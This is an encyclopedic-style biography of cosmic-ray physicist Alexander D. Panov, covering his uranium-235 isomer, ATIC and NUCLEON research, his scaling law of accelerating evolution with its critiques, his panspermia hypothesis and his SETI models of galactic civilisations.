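# Alexander D. Panov: cosmic-ray physicist and theorist of universal evolution

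## Education and work in nuclear and cosmic-ray physics

Alexander Dmitrievich Panov is a Russian experimental physicist at the Skobeltsyn Institute of Nuclear Physics, part of Moscow State University (MSU). He studies cosmic rays, the atomic nuclei and electrons that reach Earth from elsewhere in the Galaxy at close to the speed of light. Since 2002 he has also written on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which is mainly a search for artificial signals, and on universal evolution, or Big History, the study of cosmic, biological and social history as one continuous process.

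Readers outside physics know Panov mainly for arguing that the major turning points in the history of life and society have come at regularly shrinking intervals, and that this pattern cannot continue much longer. The argument depends on fitting a simple mathematical law to data and working out where that law must fail, and much of his work in physics takes the same approach.

### Degrees and posts

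Panov graduated from the MSU Physics Faculty in 1982 with a diploma thesis on exciting uranium-235 nuclei by electron impact, according to the curriculum vitae that the website All Andorra published with an interview. In 1997 he defended his candidate thesis on the electrons that uranium-235 nuclei eject, and in 2014 he defended his doctoral thesis on the energy spectra of cosmic rays.

Russia's two research degrees are the candidate of sciences, roughly equivalent to a Western PhD, and the doctor of sciences, a higher degree that requires a second dissertation and a substantial body of independent results. Many working scientists never take the higher degree. Panov is now a leading researcher, one rank above senior researcher, in the institute's Laboratory of Galactic Cosmic Rays. Some profiles are out of date. Sociostudies' *Panov, Alexander* still lists him as a senior researcher and candidate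 of sciences, though it credits him with about 130 articles.

### The uranium-235 isomer

A nucleus can hold extra energy for some time before releasing it, in a long-lived excited state called an isomer. Most nuclear transitions release thousands or millions of electronvolts, but the first excited state of uranium-235 lies only 76.737 electronvolts above the ground state, which is why Panov called the transition "ultrasoft" in his thesis title. This energy is not far above the few electronvolts involved in chemical bonds.

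The nucleus almost always releases this energy through internal conversion, transferring it directly to one of the atom's electrons, which then escapes. In most nuclei, this process involves electrons deep inside the atom, which chemical bonding hardly affects. The uranium isomer cannot free those electrons because their binding energies exceed its transition energy of 76.7 electronvolts. It can eject only the outer electrons, which form chemical bonds. Each escapes with the transition energy minus its binding energy, so the spectrum of ejected electrons shows the binding energies of the outer orbitals.

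The decay rate carries similar information. Theorists write it as

λ = a Σ N(i) w(i),

where N(i) is the number of electrons in orbital i, w(i) is the contribution of an electron in that orbital, and a contains the nuclear part. For a free uranium atom, calculations assign about 98% of the decay to the 6p electrons and about 2% to the 6d electrons. A bond that moves electrons between orbitals, or away from the nucleus, therefore changes the half-life.

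Shigekawa, Sawamura and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Chemical effects on nuclear decay of 235U isomer in the uranyl form*. They collected the isomer on copper foil, exposed it to air, and sprayed some samples with hydrogen halide gases. The half-life was 26.37 minutes after air alone and 25.32 minutes after hydrogen fluoride, a difference of about 4%. The electron spectra also contained a peak from oxygen electrons, which means the uranium nucleus had given its energy to an electron shared with a neighbouring atom.

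Panov worked on this nucleus from 1982 to 1997 and, by his own description, used its electron spectra to study problems in solid-state physics and quantum chemistry. The method still lacks a complete theory. Shigekawa and colleagues note that theorists have calculated the factors w(i) only for a neutral uranium atom, so the method cannot yet analyze a real compound precisely.

### Quantum theory and programming

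Alongside this work, Panov wrote two programming languages, in 1992 and 1998, and in 1994 he began to work on the theory of quantum measurement. His topics included the quantum Zeno effect, in which repeated observation of an unstable system slows its decay. Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk's page *Alexander D. Panov* lists his 2001 paper on how a measurement yields one of several possible outcomes.

The interview in All Andorra concerns a third theoretical problem, whether quantum particles must obey the equivalence principle. Under the weak form of the principle, all freely falling particles that start from the same conditions follow the same path. Panov took a wave packet, a compact bundle of waves that represents a particle, and calculated how its centre moves through curved space-time. When the underlying field has an extra direct coupling to the curvature, the packet leaves the expected path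 by an amount that depends on the particle's mass. He takes this as a sign that the principle does not follow automatically from the geometry of general relativity, not as a contradiction in the theory. The result applies to a possible kind of field and is not evidence that any known particle falls this way.

### ATIC

Panov moved to cosmic-ray research in 2000 with ATIC, the Advanced Thin Ionization Calorimeter, an American-led balloon experiment with Russian, Chinese and German partners. Magnetic fields in the Galaxy bend the paths of cosmic rays, so their direction of arrival is a poor guide to where they came from. Physicists instead study the energy spectrum, which is the number of particles that arrive at each energy. The spectrum closely follows a power law, with the number of particles proportional to energy raised to a fixed negative power. *Cosmic Ray Space Experiments* (2025) attributes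 this shape to the many small steps by which shock waves from exploding stars accelerate the particles. The size of the exponent is called the spectral index, and a larger index means a steeper spectrum.

The Skobeltsyn Institute had struggled with this measurement before. In the 1960s its PROTON satellites appeared to show the proton spectrum steepening above about 0.5 teraelectronvolts (TeV, a trillion electronvolts). The effect was false, caused by particles that travelled backwards out of the energy detector and added to the signal used to identify the incoming nucleus. Zatsepin, Panasyuk and colleagues (2012), including Panov, report that later balloon flights collected too little data to settle the matter. Panov's doctoral thesis, *Энергетические спектры ядер первичных космических лучей от протонов до железа* (2014), described the range from 100 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a billion electronvolts)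 to 3 TeV per nucleon as almost unexplored when the collaboration planned ATIC.

ATIC identified each particle by its electric charge, which it measured with a sheet of 4,480 small silicon cells at the top of the instrument. A passing nucleus leaves a signal proportional to the square of its charge, so a helium nucleus gives four times the signal of a proton. Because the cells were small, the analysts could trace the particle's path back to the cell it had crossed and ignore signals in other cells from particles scattered back up.

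Below the silicon, a graphite target made the nucleus break up into a shower of secondary particles, and a stack of bismuth germanate crystals measured the shower's energy. A balloon cannot lift enough material to stop a high-energy nucleus completely, so the crystals absorbed only part of its energy. For heavier nuclei, the team multiplied the measured energy by a factor from computer simulations. For protons and helium, they calculated which original spectrum would have produced the measured one. Small errors in the data can produce large false fluctuations in the calculated spectrum, so they used a standard technique, Tikhonov regularisation, to suppress them.

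ATIC flew successfully around the South Pole three times. The main results come from the second flight, which spent 20 days in the stratosphere from 29 December 2002. Panov writes in the thesis that he relied on this flight because an overloaded power supply during the first and last flights caused the instrument to miss more particles as their energy rose, which would have distorted the quantity he wanted to measure.

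A large collaboration built the instrument. For his degree, Panov defined his contribution as the data-processing system and the nuclear spectra obtained with it. The processing ranged from calibrating the detectors and correcting the crystals for temperature to reconstructing the spectra at the top of the atmosphere. He was also first author of the final report, *Energy Spectra of Abundant Nuclei of Primary Cosmic Rays* (Panov, Adams and colleagues, 2011).

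That report confirmed that the proton spectrum is steeper than the helium spectrum. Zatsepin and colleagues put the difference between their spectral indices at 0.104, with an uncertainty of less than 0.01. This difference raises the ratio of helium to protons by about 60% from 100 GeV to 10 TeV. The proton spectrum also flattened near 250 GeV and appeared to steepen again above 10 TeV. The old PROTON feature near 1 TeV was absent.

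These findings mattered because they conflicted with the usual theory, in which shock waves give every kind of nucleus the same smooth power law. The Italian-led satellite instrument PAMELA and the American balloon experiment CREAM confirmed the difference between protons and helium, and PAMELA also confirmed the flattening. To try to separate the effects of the source from those of travel through the Galaxy, Panov, Sokolskaya and Zatsepin (2017), in *Energy Spectra of Abundant Cosmic-ray Nuclei in Sources*, traced the ATIC spectra back through three models of that travel. They found that the source spectra grow steadily steeper from helium to iron. The statistical significance was just over 3.2 standard deviations (σ), well below the 5σ physicists usually require for a discovery.

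### The electron excess

ATIC became widely known in 2008, when the collaboration reported in *Nature* that it had found more electrons between 300 and 800 GeV than existing models could explain. High-energy electrons lose energy quickly and cannot travel far, so an excess would point to a nearby source, perhaps a pulsar or the decay or annihilation of dark matter. The paper's first author was Jin Chang of the Purple Mountain Observatory in China. Panov left the electron results out of his thesis, but wrote that the electron studies had made substantial use of his methods and intermediate data.

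Larger experiments did not confirm the excess in the form ATIC had reported. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope found a smooth spectrum with no prominent peak, as did AMS-02, a magnetic spectrometer on the International Space Station, in 2014. In 2017 the Chinese satellite DAMPE reported a steepening near 0.9 TeV and no ATIC-like bump below it.

Panov has continued to defend a narrower claim, that the electron spectrum contains fine structure, a set of narrow features he and his colleagues described in a 2011 paper. In the conference slides *Прямые наблюдения космических лучей*, Panov (2022) wrote that a proper test requires energy bins no wider than 8% and observation of the sky around the south celestial pole. He maintained that no experiment since ATIC had met both conditions. The first condition is reasonable for narrow features, which wide bins would smear out. It does little to defend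 the original excess, which spanned more than a factor of two in energy and would have shown up in much coarser bins. Defending that excess would require supposing that the extra electrons arrive mainly from the southern sky.

### NUCLEON and the break near 10 TV

Since 2015 Panov has worked on NUCLEON, a project led by the Skobeltsyn Institute. The Russian Earth-observation satellite Resurs-P No. 2 carried the NUCLEON detector into orbit at the end of December 2014. The detector was built to identify individual nuclei at energies from a few TeV to about 1,000 TeV. It measured energy with a small calorimeter and with a new method called KLEM, which counts the secondary particles produced when the nucleus first strikes a carbon target. KLEM needs much less mass than the calorimeter and yielded about twice as much data.

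The main claim from NUCLEON is that cosmic accelerators reach a limit near a magnetic rigidity of 10 teravolts (TV), where the spectra of protons, helium and heavier nuclei all become steeper (Atkin, Bulatov and colleagues, 2018, *A new universal cosmic-ray knee near the magnetic rigidity 10 TV*). Magnetic rigidity is a particle's momentum divided by its charge, measured in volts. Particles of equal rigidity bend equally in a magnetic field, so an accelerator should reach its limit at the same rigidity for every nucleus. Two of Panov's colleagues, V. I. Zatsepin and N. V. Sokolskaya, had predicted the 10 TV limit in 2006 from a model with three types of source. The 2018 paper lists its 21 authors in nearly alphabetical order and gives Panov's address as the contact.

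The team fitted each spectrum with two power laws joined by a bend, then simulated the experiment 10,000 times to see how often the bend would still appear despite chance variation. The results for a gradual bend were as follows.

| Nuclei | Significance, calorimeter | Significance, KLEM | Break, calorimeter | Break, KLEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protons | 2.7σ | over 3.9σ | 5.5 TV | 17.1 TV |
| Helium | 3.3σ | over 3.9σ | 18.2 TV | 12.9 TV |
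| Carbon to cobalt (charges 6–27) | 2.1σ | over 3.9σ | 22.9 TV | 3.5 TV |
| All | 3.6σ | over 3.9σ | 10.4 TV | 17.1 TV |

Atkin and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that the instrument produced the break. A fault such as a saturated detector would produce a break at the same total energy for every type of particle. But the observed break lies near 10 TeV for protons and near 100 TeV for the heavier nuclei, as expected if it occurs at the same rigidity for all of them.

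The evidence that the break is universal was weaker. For the heavier nuclei, the two methods give positions that differ by a factor of more than six, and the published claim is only that the break lies near 10 TV to within a factor of order one. The calorimeter data alone are also compatible with a single power law. In 2022 Panov gave the significance as at least 3.9σ for all groups of nuclei, which is the KLEM figure.

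By 2022 two other experiments, DAMPE and CALET, a Japanese-led detector on the space station, had confirmed the break for protons and helium. Panov acknowledged in the same slides that nobody had yet confirmed it for heavy nuclei. In November 2025 the DAMPE collaboration reported that the spectra of carbon, oxygen and iron also steepen, at a common rigidity of about 15 TV. This result strongly supports the idea of a universal break and is a better measurement of its position than NUCLEON could provide.

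The cause of the break is still unknown. The NUCLEON team suggested that it marks the highest energy to which some class of source, or one source close to the Solar System, can accelerate particles. Panov and two colleagues from the institute reviewed the state of the field in *Direct observations of cosmic rays* (Panov, Podorozhnyi and Turundaevskii, 2024). *Обсерватория лучей высокой энергии* (Подорожный, Карманов and colleagues, 2023), which Panov co-wrote, proposes an orbiting calorimeter with roughly fifty times NUCLEON's collecting power for protons. One aim is to reach the much larger break near 3,000 TeV, known since the 1950s. Physicists have so far studied that break only from the ground, through the particle showers that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere.

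## From SETI to a law of accelerating evolution

Panov took up SETI in 2002, while still working on ATIC. He decided that astronomers could not search well for other civilisations without some idea of what an old one would be like. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, he compared this to duck hunters needing to know that ducks like water. Our own civilisation, the only one available for study, has had advanced technology for only a few decades, so Panov looked for a pattern in the history of life on Earth that might also hold on other planets and help predict the future.

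### Nazaretyan's theory of crises

He found the starting point in a 2001 book by Akop Nazaretyan, *Civilisational Crises in the Context of Universal History*. Nazaretyan, a psychologist by training, was one of the founders of universal history in Russia. In a memoir written after Nazaretyan's death in February 2019, Panov recalled that a veil seemed to fall from his eyes, and he then felt like a complete idiot for not having seen it all before.

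Nazaretyan had begun by asking how nature could produce the human mind when the second law of thermodynamics favours disorder. He answered that a living system or a society keeps itself organised at the expense of its surroundings, which it gradually degrades. Eventually this causes a crisis, which Nazaretyan called "endo-exogenous" because it comes from the environment but the system's own activity has produced it. The system then either moves to a more highly organised way of living or declines. Panov valued this idea because natural selection explains why fitter forms survive, but not why some of them become more complex.

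The new way of living usually exists in a marginal form before the crisis, and it does not solve the problem permanently. Hunters of the late Old Stone Age escaped their crisis by taking up farming, but farming eventually led to the agricultural crisis of the late Middle Ages.

Nazaretyan thought that the most important crises in human societies come from a failure of "techno-humanitarian balance". As tools and weapons grow more destructive, a society needs stronger restraints on their use from morals, custom or law. If the restraints fall behind, the society ruins its environment or destroys itself in war. Nazaretyan argued that societies that failed to keep the balance had disappeared, and that bloodshed per head had fallen over time even as weapons became deadlier.

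This mechanism needs many societies, so that some can survive when others fail. It is much less reassuring for a single global civilisation, which could not learn from a failure that destroyed it. Panov accepted this, writing that a serious loss of balance under modern conditions would end civilisation on Earth.

He also credited Nazaretyan with the idea, which he found in the 1991 book *Intelligence in the Universe*, that one law of acceleration covers both biological and social evolution. Panov's contribution was to quantify that law.

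### The scaling law

Panov first presented his calculation in November 2003, at a seminar of the State Astronomical Institute in Moscow. The main English account is Panov (2005), *Scaling law of the biological evolution*. He treated the history of life and the history of humanity as one process, made up of phases separated by "biospheric revolutions", and listed 19 of these, numbered from 0 to 18. If each phase is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, the dates follow the formula

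t(n) = t* − T/aⁿ.

Here n is the number of the revolution and t(n) is its date. T is the length of the whole period under study, a is the factor by which each phase shortens, and t* is the date on which the shrinking phases converge. Panov called t* the singularity of evolution. Taking logarithms gives

lg(t* − t(n)) = lg T − n lg a,

so a plot of the time remaining before t*, on a logarithmic scale, against the number of the revolution should be a straight line. Panov's fit gave a = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. The paper does not print a fitted value for T, but the period begins with the origin of life, about 4 billion years ago.

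Anyone can check the law by starting at 4 billion years and dividing repeatedly by 2.67. The table compares the results with Panov's dates, all in years before 2004.

| n | Biospheric revolution | Panov's date | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion of animal life | 570 million | 560 million |
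| 3 | Rise of reptiles | 235 million | 210 million |
| 4 | Rise of mammals | 66 million | 79 million |
| 5 | Spread of apes | 24 million | 29 million |
| 6 | First hominids | 4–5 million | 11 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.5–2 million | 4.1 million |
| 8 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 | 1.5 million |
| 9 | Standardised stone tools | 400,000 | 580,000 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture | 100,000–150,000 | 220,000 |
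| 11 | Upper Palaeolithic | 40,000 | 81,000 |
| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 | 30,000 |
| 13 | Cities and writing | 5,000–6,000 | 11,000 |
| 14 | Iron Age empires, Axial Age | 2,750 | 4,300 |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 16 | Printing, first manufactures | 500 | 600 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 170 | 225 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 54 | 84 |

The formula matches the first six dates to within about 25%. After that, its dates are too early, by a factor of about 2.5 for the first hominids and nearly 3 for farming. Part of the mismatch comes from forcing the line to start at 4 billion years ago. A least-squares line through the same dates, with t* fixed at 2004, starts nearer 3.2 billion years ago and reduces the largest errors to slightly under a factor of two. Errors of that size look small on a plot that covers nearly eight powers of ten, and Panov described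 them as relatively small fluctuations.

Panov wrote that the formula describes the record and is not a theory of evolution, and that it cannot support serious predictions about the far future or the very distant past. He also noted, as a curiosity, that *a* is close to the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.718.

### An artefact that still predicts something

After 1950, the formula gives further revolutions in about 1984, 1996, 2001 and 2003, and then infinitely many more before the end of 2004. No real process can do this, so Panov called the singularity "only a mathematical artifact". But he concluded that if the phases have shortened in this way for 4 billion years and cannot continue to do so, another law must replace the old one near t*.

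Panov described the singularity as a "crisis of crises", a period when problems that once arrived one by one arrive together. He placed it roughly in the first half of the twenty-first century. As support, he cited other arguments that point to almost the same time, including Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of a technological singularity, when machines surpass human intelligence.

The inference is valid, but it assumes that the shortening is a fact about evolution. If the pattern comes from how people choose important events for their lists, it doesn't imply that anything has to end.

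### Who chooses the events?

Panov admitted that there is no exact method for identifying biospheric revolutions, and he offered his list as a proposal for discussion. He took his criteria from Nazaretyan and set them out in a letter, which the geophysicist and historian Sergey Tsirel quotes in his critique *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* (2020). A revolution must replace one leading group or way of life with another. The old leader must have caused the crisis, and the new one must already have existed on the margins. The old leader must also survive in a reduced role, as hunting did after the rise of farming.

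Tsirel thinks these criteria are excellent but doubts that the events meet them. One criterion is that the old leader caused the crisis, which he argues is at best a plausible hypothesis for every event on the list. James Watt's steam engine was a response to a shortage of wood in England and the poor performance of earlier pumps, which hardly amounts to a crisis of world civilisation. The rise of mammals is even harder to defend, because Panov's letter expressly rules out crises caused by a chance meteorite, and an asteroid impact is the usual explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs.

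Another weakness is that Panov took the human events on his list from the periodisations of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. Diakonov had already argued that history was accelerating towards a singularity, and Kapitza that its phases shorten by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov presented his factor of 2.67 as a more precise confirmation of such estimates, but for the human events it partly repeats a pattern that was already in his sources.

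The choice of events matters more than their dates. Panov allowed each date to move by up to 30%, which barely shows on a logarithmic plot, but leaving out an event renumbers every later one.

### Does any such list give a straight line?

Tsirel tested this with made-up lists. In one, the ratio between neighbouring intervals varied at random from 1.45 to 10.25, and in another from 1.26 to 13.86. Both produced almost the same curve as a perfectly regular list, with about as good a fit. Even a list in which some intervals grew longer towards the present fitted only slightly worse. He added that someone could choose events clustered around the late nineteenth century, or around classical antiquity, and get an equally good curve with a singularity long past.

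He suspects that the factor itself has a psychological origin. People confidently see two things as being of different orders of size only when one is at least 2.5 to 3 times as large as the other, and geologists often use steps of about that size when they classify rocks and periods. Someone looking back over history may unintentionally space out the "major" events in the same way.

Tsirel also tried the standard geological time scale, which is based mainly on fossils and wasn't designed to show acceleration. Its periods shorten geometrically from the Cretaceous to the present, but the pace is roughly constant from the Cambrian to the Jurassic and slows down in the Precambrian. He concludes that acceleration is real but patchy, and that lists like Panov's exaggerate it by counting small recent changes as equal to large ancient ones. This seems the most damaging of his tests because it replaces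 the disputed list, while the others only show that different lists would work too.

### Korotayev's comparison with Modis

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who builds mathematical models of history, gives the best reply to the charge of selection. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) admits that he had serious doubts when he first saw such calculations and still has many complaints about the choice and dating of events. He changed his mind about the calculations' value after comparing Panov's list with one that Theodore Modis compiled in Geneva and published in 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used Modis's list in *The Singularity Is Near*.

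Neither man knew of the other's work. Modis's list and the Russian version of Panov's shared no sources. Of Modis's 27 milestones, only the origin of life appears in Panov's list with much the same name and date. Modis dated the control of fire to 325,000 years ago, less than half Panov's figure.

Korotayev calculated the rate of change as one divided by the interval between events, and fitted both lists with the curve

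y = C/(t* − t)^β,

where y is the rate at time t, and C and β are constants.

| List | C | β | t* | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panov | 1.9 | 1.01 | 2027 | 99.91% |
| Modis | 2.1 | 1.003 | 2029 | 99.89% |

The striking match makes it very unlikely that Panov chose his events to suit his formula, but it is weaker evidence that evolution follows the formula. β must equal 1 if phases shorten by a constant factor, because the gap after each event is then a fixed share of the time left before t*, and so the rate varies as one over that time. Tsirel's invented lists gave nearly the same exponent. The dates of the singularity agree largely because both lists end close to the present. The remaining parameter, C, reflects how widely each author spaced his events, and Tsirel's psychological explanation of that spacing would apply to both men.

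Korotayev found a third match in world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that the past growth trend, if it continued, would make the population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Actual growth began to fall below that curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev therefore interprets Panov's singularity as the middle of a transition, after which evolution slows down, and in 2018 he thought the slowing had begun. In September 2025, he and two co-authors published an article in *Вестник Российской академии наук*, the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with a title that places the world on the threshold of a technological singularity.

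### A model of the acceleration

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, offer a possible mechanism. They assume that new things arise as combinations of existing ones, so that the number of possible innovations grows explosively as they accumulate. If M is the number of milestones so far, their equation is approximately

dM/dt = ν e^(βM),

where ν sets the time scale and β, which is not Korotayev's exponent, depends on how often combinations succeed. The rate of change then grows in proportion to its own square, which gives Korotayev's curve with an exponent of 1.

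The model shows that a simple process could produce the pattern. It does not test whether the milestones are the right ones, and Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions.

Their results do undermine the date. They obtained about 2016 from Panov's list and 2058 from Modis's, and stress that the answer depends heavily on where the data end. They illustrate this with population figures, suggesting that Charlemagne would have expected the singularity in 300 years and Napoleon in 30. Three different analysts using Panov's list, with minor differences in dating, have thus obtained 2004, 2027 and 2016.

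They also argue that the singularity disappears when the model advances in discrete time steps, as real systems do, because the total then stays finite at every date. But their own forecast, which moves from one milestone to the next, only postpones the singularity. It predicts events in 2045 and 2065, with each interval about 1.5 times shorter than the last, and if continued, the dates converge again near 2100. Bellina and colleagues warn against extending the forecast that far without new data.

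### The "Snooks–Panov vertical"

The law is often named after both Panov and Graeme Snooks, an Australian economic historian who proposed in 1996 that life accelerates by a factor of 3. Panov's 2005 paper refers to a "Snooks-Panov Algorithm", and in the same year Nazaretyan wrote an encyclopaedia entry on the "Snooks–Panov vertical". "Vertical" describes the curve of the rate of change, which steepens until it points straight up at the singularity.

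The name credits Snooks with calculating a singularity, which Korotayev points out he never did. Nazaretyan also moved the date. Panov had calculated 2004, but in *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle* Nazaretyan places a "polyfurcation", a branching into several possible futures, near the middle of the century.

### Running the law backwards

Panov used the law to estimate how long life took to arise, which nobody can yet calculate from chemistry. The first phase on his list, from the origin of life to the oxygen crisis, lasted 2.5 billion years. If the phase before it was 2.67 times as long, the chemical evolution that led to life took about 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line gives about 5.5 billion, and Panov settled on a range of 5 to 7 billion.

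Earth did not have that much time, since geological evidence allowed less than 0.2 billion years between suitable conditions and the first life. Panov concluded that the chemistry had taken place on older planets and that life had reached Earth from space (panspermia). Adding 6 billion years to the 4 billion since life appeared here puts the start of the chemistry about 10 billion years ago, close to the formation of the Galaxy's disc, where stars contain enough heavy elements for planets like Earth.

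Panov then argued that if living things can cross space, so can the hardier chemical systems that came before them. He estimated that matter from one planet would spread through most of the Galaxy's disc in about 0.2 billion years, far less time than life needed to develop. A successful system, such as a stable set of molecules that promote one another's formation, would therefore reach other planets and displace weaker rivals long before those planets could produce life on their own. The Galaxy would evolve as a single chemical system, and life would appear almost simultaneously wherever conditions allowed. It would share the same basic chemistry and the same chirality, the left- or right-handedness of its molecules. This prediction could be tested if anyone ever finds life elsewhere.

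Panov (2011), in *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-consistent Galaxy Origin of Life*, raised the natural duration of the chemistry on a single planet to about 10 billion years and simulated its spread through the Galaxy. In the simulation, it covered 70% of the disc in 300 million years. A 2014 article by Panov described how the spread might work. Meteorite impacts would knock infected rock into space, and comets would shelter the material from radiation. When one star passed another, the cloud of debris around it would infect the second system. Random stellar motions would carry the wave at about 30 kilometres per second, while the Galaxy's rotation stretched it out.

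In the 2014 article, Panov answered two biologists, Alexander Markov and Nikolai Iordansky. Markov had said that the simplest assumption is that life began on Earth, the only place where anyone has found it. Panov replied that simplicity is partly a matter of taste, since an origin on Earth also requires an unknown and complex chemical evolution. Iordansky had objected that panspermia only moves the problem somewhere else. Panov has the better answer here. Perhaps a billion planets, sharing every lucky step, could together produce life when no single planet could, so his hypothesis changes the mechanism as well as the place.

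The argument for it is much weaker. It assumes that chemistry before life followed the same law as life itself, although Panov had warned against using the formula for the very distant past. The rapid appearance of life on Earth looks like evidence that the law does not extend that far back, but Panov kept the law and proposed that the chemistry took place on other planets. His first version drew support from the match between the chemistry's natural duration and the age of the disc. There is no longer any reason to expect that match if, as his later version proposes, cooperation between planets greatly speeds up the chemistry. The conference abstract *Scaling Laws in Biological Evolution* describes such estimates of life's origin as "frankly on the borderline of science fiction". Panov called the idea a hypothesis throughout.

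### The 2008 monograph

Panov discussed the scaling law at book length in 2008, in a Russian monograph whose title translates as *Universal Evolution and the Problem of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*. The book also includes what he called the first branch of evolution, which Tsirel connects with the slowing pace of the Precambrian.

By then Panov had used the law to return to his original question. If the law holds on other planets, a civilisation spends only a few decades with advanced technology before it reaches its own singularity, and astronomers have almost no chance of detecting one in that interval. Any civilisation they do detect will probably be post-singular, having already come through the crisis.

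## His theory of galactic civilisations and his role in Russian SETI

When Panov took up SETI, astronomers in Moscow had been working on it for four decades. Iosif Shklovsky started the subject in the Soviet Union with an article in 1960 and the book *Universe, Life, Intelligence* in 1962. In 1964 his former student Nikolai Kardashev classified possible civilisations by whether they control the energy of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). Lev Gindilis was scientific secretary of the Academy of Sciences section that drew up the Soviet research programme. Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, describe a lasting disagreement over how far civilisations can grow. Kardashev thought some could command the power of a galaxy, while the radio astronomer V. S. Troitsky argued that physical and ecological limits would stop them long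 before that. Panov's theory is much closer to Troitsky's view.

### Posts

In 1992 four organisations founded the SETI Scientific and Cultural Centre in Moscow: the Tsiolkovsky Russian Academy of Cosmonautics, the Sternberg Astronomical Institute, the Astro Space Centre of the Lebedev Physical Institute, and the Academy of Sciences' Scientific Council on Astronomy. Gindilis led the centre until 2012, when Panov took over, according to *Проблема SETI*, Panov's (2020) slides for a talk at the Sternberg institute. The centre holds seminars, and Gindilis and Gurvits credit it with a major part in coordinating the field. Observatories and research institutes make the observations. In 2015 Panov's own institute and the Special Astrophysical Observatory began a SETI programme on RATAN-600, a large radio telescope in the North Caucasus.

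As of November 2026, Panov also chaired the section "Life and Mind in the Universe" of the Scientific Council on Astronomy. He has offered a lecture course on SETI at the MSU Physics Faculty. He also co-edited the papers of an international symposium held in St Petersburg in June 2011, where he presented his panspermia hypothesis and his theory of galactic populations. Dumas and Panov (2015) warn in *Third IAA Symposium on Searching for Life Signature* that the papers were not peer-reviewed.

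### The Drake equation without a steady state

The American astronomer Frank Drake devised the usual formula for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are able and willing to communicate. Panov (2017), in *Dynamical Generalizations of the Drake Equation*, writes it as

N = R · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L.

R is the number of stars the Galaxy forms each year, averaged over its history. The factor fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The factors fl, fi and fc are the shares of planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and begins to communicate. L is the average number of years a civilisation communicates.

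The factors before L in the Drake equation give the birth rate of communicating civilisations. If one civilisation begins to communicate each year and each lasts 1,000 years, there are 1,000 at any time. This holds only once births and deaths balance. Panov objected that the young Galaxy had no civilisations, so their number must have grown at some point, and that the rate of star formation has varied greatly. A civilisation may also appear billions of years after its star, in which case today's birth rate depends on how many stars formed in the distant past.

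His linear theory, which he first published in 2007, keeps track of these delays. Take civilisations of age ω at time T, around stars of mass M that were τ years old when the civilisation appeared. Their number is

n = R(M, T − τ − ω) · S(M, τ + ω) · B(M, τ) · C(M, ω).

Here R is the rate at which such stars were forming τ + ω years earlier, and S is the probability that the star has survived since then. B is the probability per year that a civilisation appears when the star reaches age τ, and C is the probability that it is still communicating ω years later. Summing over all masses and ages gives the total. The Drake equation is the special case in which star formation is constant, stars last indefinitely and civilisations develop quickly.

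With real data on star formation, the number of civilisations rises and falls. The Galaxy formed stars fastest when its disc was about 5 billion years old, and the number of civilisations peaks later because they take time to develop. In Panov's main calculation, the disc's present age of about 12 billion years is close to this peak. If his panspermia hypothesis is right and life appeared across the Galaxy almost simultaneously, there should be another, sharper peak. He put the origin of life 6 billion years after the disc began to form and allowed 5 billion years for civilisations to develop. The uncertainties are large enough that humanity could be living before or after that peak.

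Gindilis and Gurvits call this the "most rigorous" treatment of the problem by Russian researchers. The praise is fair for the mathematics, though Gindilis was not an independent judge. The theory predicts when civilisations should be relatively common, but the height of the wave is proportional to quantities nobody knows, including biological ones that better equations cannot supply.

### From silence to contact

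The linear theory treats civilisations as if they never affect one another, an assumption Panov dropped in his non-linear theory. He mentioned that advanced civilisations might create stars or spread life, but worked out only the effects of communication. He also restricted the calculation to what he called extrovert civilisations, for which contact is useful and prolongs the period of communication.

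Each civilisation has a "quality" q, which averages 1 for those that have never made contact. Contact raises it according to

dqA/dω = k(qA) · qA · Σ qB,

where A is the civilisation in question, the sum runs over its partners B, and k sets how much it gains. Panov assumed that a civilisation's expected lifetime is 1,000 × q² years and that two civilisations can communicate across 400 × (qA qB)^(1/5) light-years. Doubling the quality of both partners therefore makes them last four times as long but extends their range by only about a third.

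The whole population follows the equation

∂ρ/∂T = f(T) ρ₀(q) − Λ(q) ρ − ∂(jρ)/∂q.

The density ρ of civilisations with quality q changes through births, f(T)ρ₀(q), deaths, Λ(q)ρ, and the movement of existing civilisations to higher quality at speed j. That speed depends on how many other civilisations are within range, allowing for signal travel time. This creates positive feedback, since contact makes civilisations last longer, which leaves more of them to contact.

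Panov solved the equation numerically while slowly raising the birth rate. At first the Galaxy held fewer than 2,000 civilisations and few found a partner. At about 1.35 births a year, when the probability of finding one had reached only 5%, the feedback raised the population roughly tenfold, and each civilisation had about ten partners on average. When Panov lowered the birth rate again, contact kept the population high even below 1.35 births a year, until the probability of finding a partner dropped to about 50%. Over a range of birth rates, contact can therefore be either rare or widespread, depending on the Galaxy's past. In an earlier version of *Dynamical Generalizations of the Drake Equation*, Panov (2011) asked which state the Galaxy is in now, but left the question open.

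| Input | Panov's choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| History of star formation | Peak about 5 billion years after the disc began | Observations |
| Masses and lifetimes of stars | Published distributions | Observations and stellar theory |
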